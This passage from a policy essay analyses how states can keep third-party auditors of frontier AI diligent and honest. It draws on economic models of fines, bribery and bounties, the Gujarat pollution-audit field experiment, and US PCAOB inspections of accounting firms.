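Let *e* be the probability that a high-quality auditor loses its payment in this way. It now earns *r_h* + *g*(1 − *e*), and the condition for high quality becomes

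*g*(*q*(1 − *p_l*²) − *e*) > *r_l* − *r_h*.

The table gives the payment that the state must exceed when the gap is 1 and low-quality auditors catch nobody.

| Discovery rate (*q*) | No mistakes | *e* = 5% | *e* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.22 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 5 | 6.67 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | No payment works |
| 5% | 20 | No payment works | No payment works |

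The auditor's incentive to work harder depends on the difference between *q* and *e*, so mistakes matter little when the state discovers most misses but can destroy the incentive when it discovers few. A state that took back 30% of payments by lottery would catch many bad auditors but give nobody a reason to work harder, because good auditors would be just as likely to lose their payments.

More reviews can therefore make a state's oversight less effective. Suppose a state expands its reviews by hiring people who don't understand AI testing, and *q* rises from 20% to 30% while *e* rises from 2% to 15%. The payment it needs then rises from about 5.6 to 6.7. *e* could conceivably even exceed *q*, in which case the scheme would favour auditors who kept sparse records. This could happen because careful auditors record more, including the tests they had no time to run, which gives an inexpert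 reviewer more to criticise.

### Fines

A state with little money could fine auditors for the misses it discovers. With a fine of *F* on top of the lost payment, the condition is

(*g* + *F*)(*q*(1 − *p_l*²) − *e*) > *r_l* − *r_h*.

If *q* is 10% and the state makes no mistakes, the payment and the fine must together exceed 10. A payment of 1.2 with a fine just above 8.8 therefore motivates auditors as much as a payment just above 10 with no fine. It is much cheaper, because good auditors never pay the fine.

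Economists of crime have long argued that large fines can make up for a low chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, explain that if an offender could pay a larger fine, the state can raise the fine, spend less on detection and deter just as many people. The offender's wealth limits how large the fine can be, and many AI auditors are small. If an auditor could pay no more than 2 before going bankrupt, it would have at most 3.2 at risk, and the scheme would fail at any *q* below about 31%. The state could ask for a bond, an idea that Polinsky and Shavell trace to Becker and Stigler. A bond would stop an auditor from escaping a fine through bankruptcy, but a firm that can't pay a fine of 8.8 probably can't deposit 8.8 either.

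Fines also make the state's mistakes more harmful, because good auditors may leave. Suppose *q* is 10% and *e* is 2%. The payment and fine must now total 12.5. A good auditor expects to lose 2% of that, or 0.25, to mistaken penalties, which is more than the 0.2 it makes from a payment of 1.2. Raising the payment to 1.25 would let it break even, and the state would still pay only a tenth of the 12.5 it would have to pay without a fine. But the auditor would face a 2% risk of a fine nine times its payment, for no profit. If *e* were 5%, the auditor would need a payment of 2 to break even, and the fine would be 18. Few small firms would accept those terms, and the most careful ones might be the first to refuse.

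Bova and colleagues tested a penalty of 5 for auditors who fail to prevent an AI disaster, while keeping the usual payment of 1.2. Low-quality auditing disappeared for all but the lowest risks. They find this approach somewhat appealing because auditors don't stand to win the race for a breakthrough, so a much smaller penalty can influence them than would influence a developer.

The exception for low risks matters because many of the dangers that worry governments most are unlikely in any one year but terrible if they happen. A disaster triggers the penalty, so the expected penalty falls as the risk falls. At a 60% risk, a low-quality auditor with an unsafe developer expects to lose 3. At a 1% risk it expects to lose 0.05, far too little to outweigh a profit gap of 1.

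Bova and colleagues also warn that nobody would take part in the market if good auditors were likely to face large fines. They consider a fine acceptable if good auditors have high detection rates, or have strong evidence that they did everything they could and were honest about their uncertainty. These conditions seem fair, but somebody has to judge whether an auditor did everything it could, and this takes expertise that a weak state lacks.

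### Paying for silence

An auditor may also do the work, find a danger and agree to keep quiet about it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied organisations in which some members can collude in this way, and concluded that collusion may greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and what people report up the hierarchy.

An auditor that stays silent has probability *q* of both losing its payment *g* and paying the fine *F*. Silence therefore costs it *q*(*g* + *F*) on average, so it gains from any larger bribe.

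Suppose the payment is $2 million, the fine is $4 million and *q* is 25%. The auditor's price for silence is then $1.5 million, which is 25% of the $6 million it could lose. If a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a cursory one, the scheme gives the auditor enough reason to do the thorough one. Now suppose the auditor finds a danger that would delay a new model by two months and cost the developer $40 million. If the state would impose the same delay once it discovered the miss, silence saves the developer 75% of $40 million, or $30 million. Any bribe between $1.5 million and $30 million leaves both of them better off. To rule out a deal, the state would have to put more than $120 million of the auditor's money at risk, or raise *q* to about 87%.

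Keeping an auditor honest takes a much larger incentive than making it diligent, because the state has to outweigh the value of a product launch rather than just the cost of an audit.

A developer could bribe an auditor with a long contract or a well-paid job, which the state could hardly tell from ordinary business. Polinsky and Shavell note that an enforcer who has taken one bribe can demand another by threatening to report the offence anyway, which might deter the offender from paying at all. But they add that an enforcer who wants more bribes in future has a reason to keep its word. This could apply to AI auditors, who would deal with the same few developers year after year.

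The developer might prefer to pay the auditor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from an agreement to misreport what the auditor found. In the example above, an auditor who skips the work saves $1 million, so it would accept any bribe over $500,000. Skipping the work also leaves no hidden finding for the state to uncover later, which probably lowers *q*. Bac and Kucuksenel show that an employer can ignore this kind of deal if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Frontier AI audits are expensive and may find nothing, so a government probably can't ignore it.

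Harsher penalties for developers make collusion with auditors harder to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree's *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) models shareholders who rely on an auditor to check a manager who knows more than they do. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer, and so the cost of keeping the auditor honest. The paper concludes that maximum deterrence is undesirable even if punishments can be unlimited and auditing is free. This complicates the case for strict penalties on AI developers. If the state shut out every developer that an auditor caught, it could make do with less capable auditors, but a caught developer might pay up to the value of its whole business to keep the auditor quiet.

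Polinsky and Shavell disagree, and still recommend the largest possible fine for offenders. The answers differ because the two models have different aims. Kofman and Lawarree count the cost of preventing bribes, while Polinsky and Shavell begin with a state that doesn't try to prevent them. In that setting, a bribe is itself a kind of punishment, and it grows with the fine. In their numerical example, the fine is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 11%, which should deter anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence. If enforcers instead take bribes of $7,000 and extort money from some innocent people, only those who would gain less than $539 are deterred. So a corrupt auditor is still better than none, as long as developers have to pay it.

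This is less reassuring with AI, because having to pay a $1.5 million bribe would not deter a developer with $40 million at stake, and the public would be falsely assured of safety. Bova and colleagues, who leave collusion out of their model, accept that captured auditors could be worse than no regulation because they act as a smokescreen. They argue that capture is less likely with many private auditors, since a company would struggle to collude with most of them. But if a developer needs only one favourable report, it only has to win over one auditor.

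Punishing corrupt auditors more heavily may also fail. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, modelled an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and may take bribes from it, and found that a higher penalty for corruption can lead to more pollution. The likely reason is that the hope of a bribe motivates the inspector to look for pollution, and a penalty removes that motive without replacing it. They regard bribery as an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and think society should eliminate it. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this conclusion depends on fines having no upper limit.

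Many AI auditors would presumably refuse a bribe whatever the state did, but the state can't tell which ones. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarree (1996) consider a mixture of honest and dishonest auditors. To deter collusion, the employer has to reward all of them for refusing bribes, including those who would have refused anyway. If it doesn't pay these rewards, the dishonest auditors weaken deterrence. Kofman and Lawarree raise the possibility that tolerating some collusion is cheaper. That might be sensible for minor faults in a consumer product, but much less so for a model that could help somebody build a weapon.

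### Why bounties need a capable state too

Bounties look better once bribery is a concern. An auditor who keeps quiet gives up the bounty whether or not the state would have found out. A bounty of *R* therefore raises the bribe needed to keep the auditor quiet from *q*(*g* + *F*) to *R* + *q*(*g* + *F*), and *R* does not shrink as *q* falls. In the example with the delayed model, a bounty of $28.5 million would be enough to block a deal. Bounties may help keep auditors honest even if they do little to make them diligent.

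These rewards are harder to fund when the developer's punishment is a delay rather than a fine. The state could pass the money from a fine on to the auditor, and no bribe could then make both the developer and the auditor better off. A two-month delay costs the developer $40 million but raises nothing for the state.

The state must also check whether the accusation is true. Suppose an auditor can invent a violation to collect a bounty of *R*, and the state exposes false claims with probability *v* and penalizes each one it exposes by *L*. Lying is profitable when (1 − *v*)*R* > *vL*, or *v* < *R*/(*R* + *L*). To remove the profit, the state must expose at least half of all false claims if the bounty and the penalty are equal, and all of them if there is no penalty. Bova and colleagues expect the temptation to lie to be strongest when developers are as safe as possible, because auditors then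 have no real violations to report.

False accusations are unfair to developers and also make them less careful. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a fine that costs offenders an average of $1,000 and innocent people an average of $200, because enforcers sometimes frame innocent people or threaten to. Breaking the law then adds only $800 to what a person expects to pay. An AI developer that expected bad reports whatever it did would have little reason to spend money on safety.

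For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell find that the best reward for enforcers may be quite low where framing is the main worry and quite high where bribery is. They also conclude, to their surprise, that the state should not punish enforcers for extortion. If it did, some enforcers would extort money anyway, and others would frame innocent people instead of taking their money, which is worse. An auditor with the power to delay a product launch could extort a developer in the same way.

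The second method in Becker and Stigler closely resembles a bounty, since it makes enforcers partners of the victims and gives them a share of the compensation. One safeguard in such proposals is that an enforcer who loses a case pays the defendant's legal costs, but this relies on courts that can tell a good case from a bad one. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a response to Becker and Stigler, suggests that private enforcement is clearly better than public enforcement in fewer areas than they believed.

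Still, the state can check an accusation more easily than it can discover a problem the auditor missed. The auditor has to say what it found, so the state knows where to look. The developer has a strong reason to challenge a false claim and will supply evidence against it. Nobody has a similar reason to challenge a false clean report, because the auditor and the developer both benefit from it. A state with a small expert staff might therefore be able to run a bounty scheme honestly even if it could not enforce a revocable payment.

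### Who makes the state check?

So far *q* has been fixed, but in practice a government chooses how hard to check. Checking costs money and annoys powerful companies.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. The regulators could be public agencies or private firms to which a government has delegated the job. They receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement has a cost, and punishing an unsafe developer costs extra. A regulator that enforces the rules therefore always earns less than one that doesn't, and in the long run nobody enforces them, however severe the punishment for developers. Users then adopt unsafe AI without protection if it is still of some use, and avoid AI altogether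 if it does more harm than good.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the government rewards regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. Like other bounties, this reward stops motivating enforcement once violations become rare. In one version, enforcement costs 0.5 and the reward is worth 1.5 after the cost of punishing the developer. If all users adopt AI, regulators gain from enforcing the rules only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This can produce an endless cycle in which regulators crack down, developers improve, regulators stop enforcing and developers cut corners again. If unsafe AI is harmful to users, simulations with finite populations show no adoption at all.

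In the second remedy, users check the regulator's record and refuse to adopt AI if the record is bad. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its funding, which is worth 4 in the simulations. If developers are safe and users trust good regulators, enforcement earns the regulator 4 minus its cost, and neglect earns nothing. Enforcement is therefore worthwhile at a cost of 0.5 but not at 5, and the simulations confirm this. At the low cost, users trust AI, developers make it safe and regulators enforce the rules, whatever the reward for catching offenders. At the high cost, careful users are not enough to keep regulators enforcing. These users can even end up worse off, because they turn down AI that would have been of some use to them without regulation.

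An agency without experts, tools or access has to spend much more on each effective check, so a weak state has less reason to check as well as less ability. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments invest in their own ability to assess large AI systems and subsidise organisations that show promise in making regulation more effective.

Users probably could not discipline the regulators of frontier AI in this way. A customer who finds a chatbot useful may not care about dangers that fall mostly on other people. The model also makes regulators' records public from the start.

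*Media and responsible AI governance*, a 2025 successor, models commentators who can supply that information. They gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. If users follow their advice, the model's payoffs imply that investigating is worthwhile only when it costs less than the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the difference in reputation between being right and being wrong. If a commentator who guesses is wrong 10% of the time and that difference is 4, for example, it will investigate only if the cost is below 0.4. Commentators would therefore investigate least where investigation costs most, which is also where a weak state most needs their help.

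Another successor, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the roles of user, developer and regulator. The models were less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicts, though GPT-4o was more optimistic than Mistral Large. Letting users trust conditionally tended to make developers and regulators behave worse. This casts some doubt on the second remedy, but not much, because a language model reading a table of payoffs doesn't face the budgetary and political pressures that a real regulator does.

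Other recent models assume that enforcement works. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that enforcing a minimum level of safety leads companies to invest more in safety, but does not address how a regulator would know a company's level of safety. Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, gives the regulator only a background role and holds the audit mechanism fixed.

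*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that a developer who sells unsafe AI is always penalised. It finds that safe AI spreads when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally. If unsafe AI were discovered only a fraction *q* of the time, the penalty would have to exceed that cost divided by *q*, just as an auditor's payment must. Users in the model can also punish developers themselves, because a user who checks every time stops buying after one bad experience, and the developer loses all later sales. That could make up for a weak state where users can see the harm for themselves, but not where only an expert auditor could find the danger.

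## Does checking auditors make them report truthfully?

Much of the best evidence comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year field experiment in Gujarat. Some auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements, while others worked much as before. Among the auditors who knew this, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants they audited polluted less.

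### The old system

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which is responsible for about 20,000 plants, had too few staff to inspect them all. In 1995, farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the High Court ordered independent audits of polluting plants. 3ie, a grant-making organisation that helped fund the experiment, recounts this history in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send the board a yearly report.

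Auditors faced strict rules, but the board reviewed their reports mostly as a formality because it considered them too unreliable to use. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them.

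Auditors were evidently skipping some of the work. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid about $480 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new scheme and left the other 240 under the old one.

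In the new scheme, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool, which covered the work and left a small profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but got no warning of the visits.

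In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700. The average stayed at $900.

Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old scheme. The researchers did not tell the auditors about these visits or use them to set anyone's pay, so the visits show how truthful the reports were under that scheme.

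### What happened to the reports

The gap was widest for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors in the old scheme reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but only 41% were in the back-checks. The auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up figures that showed plants barely complying.

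The next table covers all the pollutants together. The figures for the new scheme follow from the paper's regression estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scheme | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New scheme | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Some false reporting continued under the new scheme. Auditors placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% in that range.

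In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both schemes at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two schemes and found that those under the new scheme were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. These firms could already measure pollution accurately and did so when they had a reason to, which means better auditors do not explain the improvement.

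### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both schemes. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new scheme. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. The researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

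The average reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. So the dirtiest plants polluted less, but few plants that had been breaking the law began to obey it.

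The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in less than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, but in over 70% when they found pollution more than ten times the limit. Truthful audits changed what plants did only where these penalties were likely.

Plants could also avoid auditors. About 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year, although the official penalty was closure. The new scheme did not clearly change that share. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audits.

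### Which part of the scheme worked?

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks as one package. There were too few plants to test each part separately, so the results don't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, back-checks have to outweigh the business an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. If nobody checks the audits, an auditor can keep a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant.

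Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Firms working in both schemes had the extra income whichever plant they were visiting, but they reported honestly more often only under the new scheme. The new fee was also only about $420 above the old average, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more than faking it. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

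There is some evidence that back-checks by themselves make auditors report more truthfully. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant in the old scheme reported more accurately at other plants in that scheme, presumably because they realised they might be checked there too. This comparison was not randomized, and Duflo and colleagues call it tentative.

The accuracy pay also seems to have made reports more truthful. Reported pollution in the new scheme fell during the first year, as plants cleaned up, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began. There was no similar jump in the old scheme. But every auditor in the new scheme moved to accuracy pay at the same time, so another change at the start of the second year could have caused the jump.

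These results are better than the simple model of revocable payments would predict. Suppose an auditor would lose its $900 fee if a back-check exposed a false report, and the chance of a back-check was 20%. Faking the report would cost it $180 on average but save it $520. The actual penalty was even weaker. In the first year, auditors kept their fees however inaccurate their reports were. In the second year, the largest possible difference in pay was $350, which was less than the cost of the work.

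The auditors may have been thinking about their whole business instead of one fee. An auditor that lost its certification would have lost every client, and one with many clients was likely to face a back-check somewhere. If it faked reports at ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, it would have only an 11% chance of avoiding them all. This suggests that a state can keep auditors truthful with a fairly low rate of checking if they have many clients and a valuable licence to lose.

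### Who did the checking?

The state supplied little of the capacity for these checks. The research team assigned the auditors and paid them with money it had raised for the study from funders including 3ie and the US National Science Foundation. Engineering colleges supplied the people and equipment for the back-checks. The colleges had plenty of experience because they were certified to audit the most polluting class of plants, and they did not compete to audit the plants in the experiment.

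The board wrote to the plants about the new rules, and it could withdraw an auditor's certification or shut down a plant. Auditors responded to what they thought the board might do. They and the plants had reason to take the threat seriously, because about a tenth of the plants had lost their power or water at least once in the year before the experiment. At the end of the first year, though, the board received only summary figures on auditors' accuracy, without the detail it would have needed to penalise specific plants, and inaccurate auditors had still kept their fees. The discovery rate, which counts only the misses that the state acts on, was therefore probably lower than the rate of back-checks suggests.

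A news report, *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), describes the state as using the new audits to enforce its pollution laws. Duflo and colleagues did not measure this. Their evidence on penalties comes from the board's own inspections, and they presume that plants cleaned up because the plants expected the board to receive more reliable reports.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the scheme's costs at about $1,300 per plant, including equipment to reduce pollution, and its benefits at about $7,300, but they warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

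### More inspections by the regulator

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment that the same team ran alongside the first. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the board to allocate the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers argue that the extra inspectors were visiting the wrong plants. When the board chose where to send inspectors, it visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. The extra visits were random and found fewer extreme violators. Because the board kept its harshest penalties for those violators, most of the extra visits gave plants little to worry about. In the researchers' simulations, inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number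 of random ones.

Random back-checks of auditors are still useful, since those in the first experiment were meant to keep every auditor uncertain, and they worked. But random inspections are a poor way to find the worst offenders when the state already has some idea of who they are. A state that oversees auditors needs to keep them all uncertain and also find the worst offenders, which supports the mix of random and targeted reviews that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI.

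Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### What the regulator kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit system, had to agree to any change and didn't do so until 2015. Since then, the board's software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. J-PAL describes this as a statewide expansion of the tested reforms.

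The back-checks did not continue in the form the experiment tested. 3ie found that in 2019 board officials were still reading audit reports themselves instead of sending academics to repeat the measurements. Several officials said on-site checks were in the "pipeline", but none explained the delay. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, could be responsible.

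Gujarat therefore kept the parts that software could handle and postponed the part that would need skilled people every year. Under the remaining scheme, auditors have less reason to please a plant but little reason to be thorough. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports how accurate the audits have been since 2015, so it is unclear how much of the original improvement lasted.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the reform but did not adopt it. They had no system of independent auditors to build on, and it was doubtful whether they had the legal power to create one.

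In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules on environmental audits that require auditors to be assigned at random. However, the rules' list of auditors' tasks includes audits assigned by a project's own developer, which may be a loophole. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. A designated agency must monitor auditors' performance, but the provision assigning it this job does not mention back-checks.

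Regulators may not have enough staff to do back-checks. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that nearly half of the approved posts at state pollution boards were vacant (5,671 of 11,562). The ministry intends the new auditors to supplement these boards, so the boards could have to check the auditors' work while relying on them to make up for the staff shortage.

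Gujarat has meanwhile found a way to depend less on auditors. In Surat, devices in factory chimneys do some of the work of inspectors by sending the board continuous readings of particulates. The board used these readings to start a market in which plants trade permits to pollute. J-PAL reports that plants in the market cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with plants under the usual rules.

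### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, but believe that auditors face the same conflict of interest in every market of this kind. Frontier AI developers mostly choose and pay their evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did. The experiment is a good reason to worry about this arrangement and to doubt that certification and limits on repeat business will fix it if nobody checks the reports.

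The size of the improvement is a poor guide to what back-checks would do for AI. The old system had so much fabrication that it left unusual room for improvement, while AI evaluators with a scientific reputation to protect probably invent far fewer results. A critic on the blog gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "straw-man" and thought it obvious that independent auditors would do better than auditors whom the plants had selected and paid. This is a little unfair, since nobody had yet measured the difference.

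The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure soot, so better incentives were enough to produce better reports. AI auditors are more likely to miss problems even when they try hard to find them, because they may not know how to detect a dangerous capability or a weakness in a company's security. Incentives could encourage them to invest in better methods, but that would take longer than the few months in which the Gujarat auditors changed their behaviour.

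Back-checks are also harder to interpret in AI. In Gujarat, the auditor and the back-checker used the same standard procedure, and the law set a limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre of gas. If one reported 140 and the other 400, one of them had probably made a mistake or lied. A state could rerun an AI auditor's tests on the same version of a model, which should expose invented results. But repeating a badly designed test would miss the same dangers. And if two reviewers disagree about whether a company takes safety seriously enough, and there is no detailed standard, the state could easily punish the one who is right.

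A theoretical paper by Rahman suggests a different check, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Duflo and colleagues thought back-checks could replace this check in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own. A state might give AI auditors a model with a hidden flaw and see who finds it. That would test skill as well as honesty, but only for flaws that someone knows how to plant.

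Because there are few frontier developers, each auditor would have few clients and a better chance of avoiding back-checks. If each client's audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor with two clients has a 64% chance of avoiding any, compared with 11% for an auditor with ten. Ranking auditors by accuracy, as was done to set pay in the second year, would mean little with three or four auditing firms. Random assignment would also be weaker, because with three auditors a developer would get each one every three years on average and could still reward a friendly one later. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments should probably last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

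But a state with only a handful of audits to check could check them all. Brundage and colleagues suggest a price of $1 million for a moderately thorough audit, so repeating ten a year would cost about $10 million, which a national government could afford. Finding people to do the work would be harder, because AI has no pool of independent experts like the one in Gujarat's engineering colleges.

Surprise checks would also be difficult to arrange. Plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their filters that day, which is one reason the unannounced back-checks were valuable. An AI developer controls access to its models and records, so a state could make surprise checks only if the law required the developer to open them at short notice.

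## What happened in accounting, medical devices and credit ratings when auditors were or were not checked?

In accounting, medical devices and credit ratings, private firms vouch for other companies, which usually pay their fees. Governments have checked these firms to very different degrees, so their history shows what strong or weak oversight can do over a longer period than the two-year experiment in Gujarat covered.

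### Company accounts before 2002

A company listed on a US stock exchange must hire and pay an accounting firm to audit its yearly accounts. Investors see the auditor's opinion but not the evidence behind it.

Until 2002, accountants mostly checked one another. Every three years, each large firm hired another accounting firm to review its quality controls, under a programme run by the profession's association. A Public Oversight Board supervised the programme, but it had no legal powers and depended on the profession for money. In 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wanted the board to look into whether the big firms were following the rules on independence, but the association refused to pay for the work.

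The largest accounting firms kept passing their reviews. Deloitte gave its rival Arthur Andersen a clean report about a month after Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, collapsed in an accounting scandal. The review did not cover Andersen's work for Enron.

The discovery rate under this system was probably close to zero. A firm that embarrassed a rival might later be reviewed by that rival, and a bad review carried hardly any penalty. The SEC could punish auditors, but it usually learned of a bad audit only after the client had got into trouble.

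### Inspections by a public board

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the audit team. They pick most audits for apparent risk and a few at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). If the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, the inspectors record a "Part I.A deficiency". The share of a firm's inspected audits with such a deficiency is the usual measure of its performance.

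A deficiency differs from a miss, because an auditor can reach the right answer on too little evidence. The PCAOB (2026) warns in its report on the accounting firm KPMG that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. An audit without a deficiency can also be a miss, because the PCAOB's inspections review the quality of an audit rather than back-check its result.

PCAOB inspections are still expensive. Staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms in 2025, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The PCAOB's budget that year was about $400 million, or roughly $500,000 for each audit examined, although the money also paid for writing standards, punishing offenders and inspecting the auditors of brokers.

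Most of this money comes from a compulsory fee on the users of audits. The fee for 2026 is $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest (Thomson Reuters, *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*, 2026). The accounting firms cannot cut off the PCAOB's funding by refusing to pay, as they could with its predecessor.

### Did inspections improve audits?

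To measure the effect of inspections, researchers have looked for cases where only some auditors were inspected. Comparing audits before and after 2002 would show little about that effect, because Sarbanes-Oxley also made executives personally certify their accounts and made companies report on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud. Enron's collapse and the end of Andersen had also frightened auditors.

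The PCAOB did not inspect every audit firm at once, and companies end their financial years in different months, so some accounts came under the new system earlier than others. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used these differences in timing to study how strongly investors reacted when a company announced unexpectedly high or low profits. The reactions became stronger once inspections began, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable. This is good evidence about investors' confidence, but confidence can be misplaced, and inspections that reassured investors without finding any problems might have the same effect for a while.

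Foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors from their own countries. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect these auditors too, but some governments would not let it. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. The two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls and more often warned that a client might not survive. Their clients also manipulated profits less.

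Lamoreaux found the same pattern whether or not the auditor's country had its own audit regulator, so the PCAOB seems to have added something even where another public body already oversaw auditors. The comparison was not an experiment, and countries that refused inspectors may have differed in other ways that began to matter at the same time, though the lack of an earlier gap makes this less likely.

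Warnings that a client might not survive are also a doubtful sign of audit quality. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia tested measures of audit quality against the PCAOB's inspection records and found that audits with these warnings had more deficiencies. Auditors may sometimes use a warning as a disclaimer when their work is weak. Lamoreaux's other two measures have this problem to a lesser degree.

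Auditors who fear inspectors could protect themselves by criticising every client, and revocable payments would create the same false-alarm problem for AI auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, looked for this problem. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm then issued more adverse opinions on clients' controls. These opinions were warranted, so the auditors had not simply become harsher. The auditors' fees also rose, presumably because they were doing more work.

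The result is more impressive because auditors had reasons to ignore the inspectors. DeFond and Lennox point out that clients are more likely to dismiss an auditor who charges higher fees or issues an unfavorable opinion. They add that inspectors do not choose audits at random, so fixing the faults they find might do little to improve an audit firm's other work.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits spread to an auditor's other clients. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection alone had achieved. The audit firms probably changed their training and procedures for all their clients. An AI auditor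 might do the same after a review of its work for one frontier client, but only if it had other clients and used similar methods for them.

China's government kept PCAOB inspectors out for years. It granted access in 2022, after a 2020 US law threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors. The first inspections found deficiencies in all four audits examined at KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and in three of four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. Eight risky audits are a tiny sample, and first inspections often go badly, but the PCAOB had no way of knowing about these deficiencies while it was shut out.

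### When auditors learn what the inspectors will check

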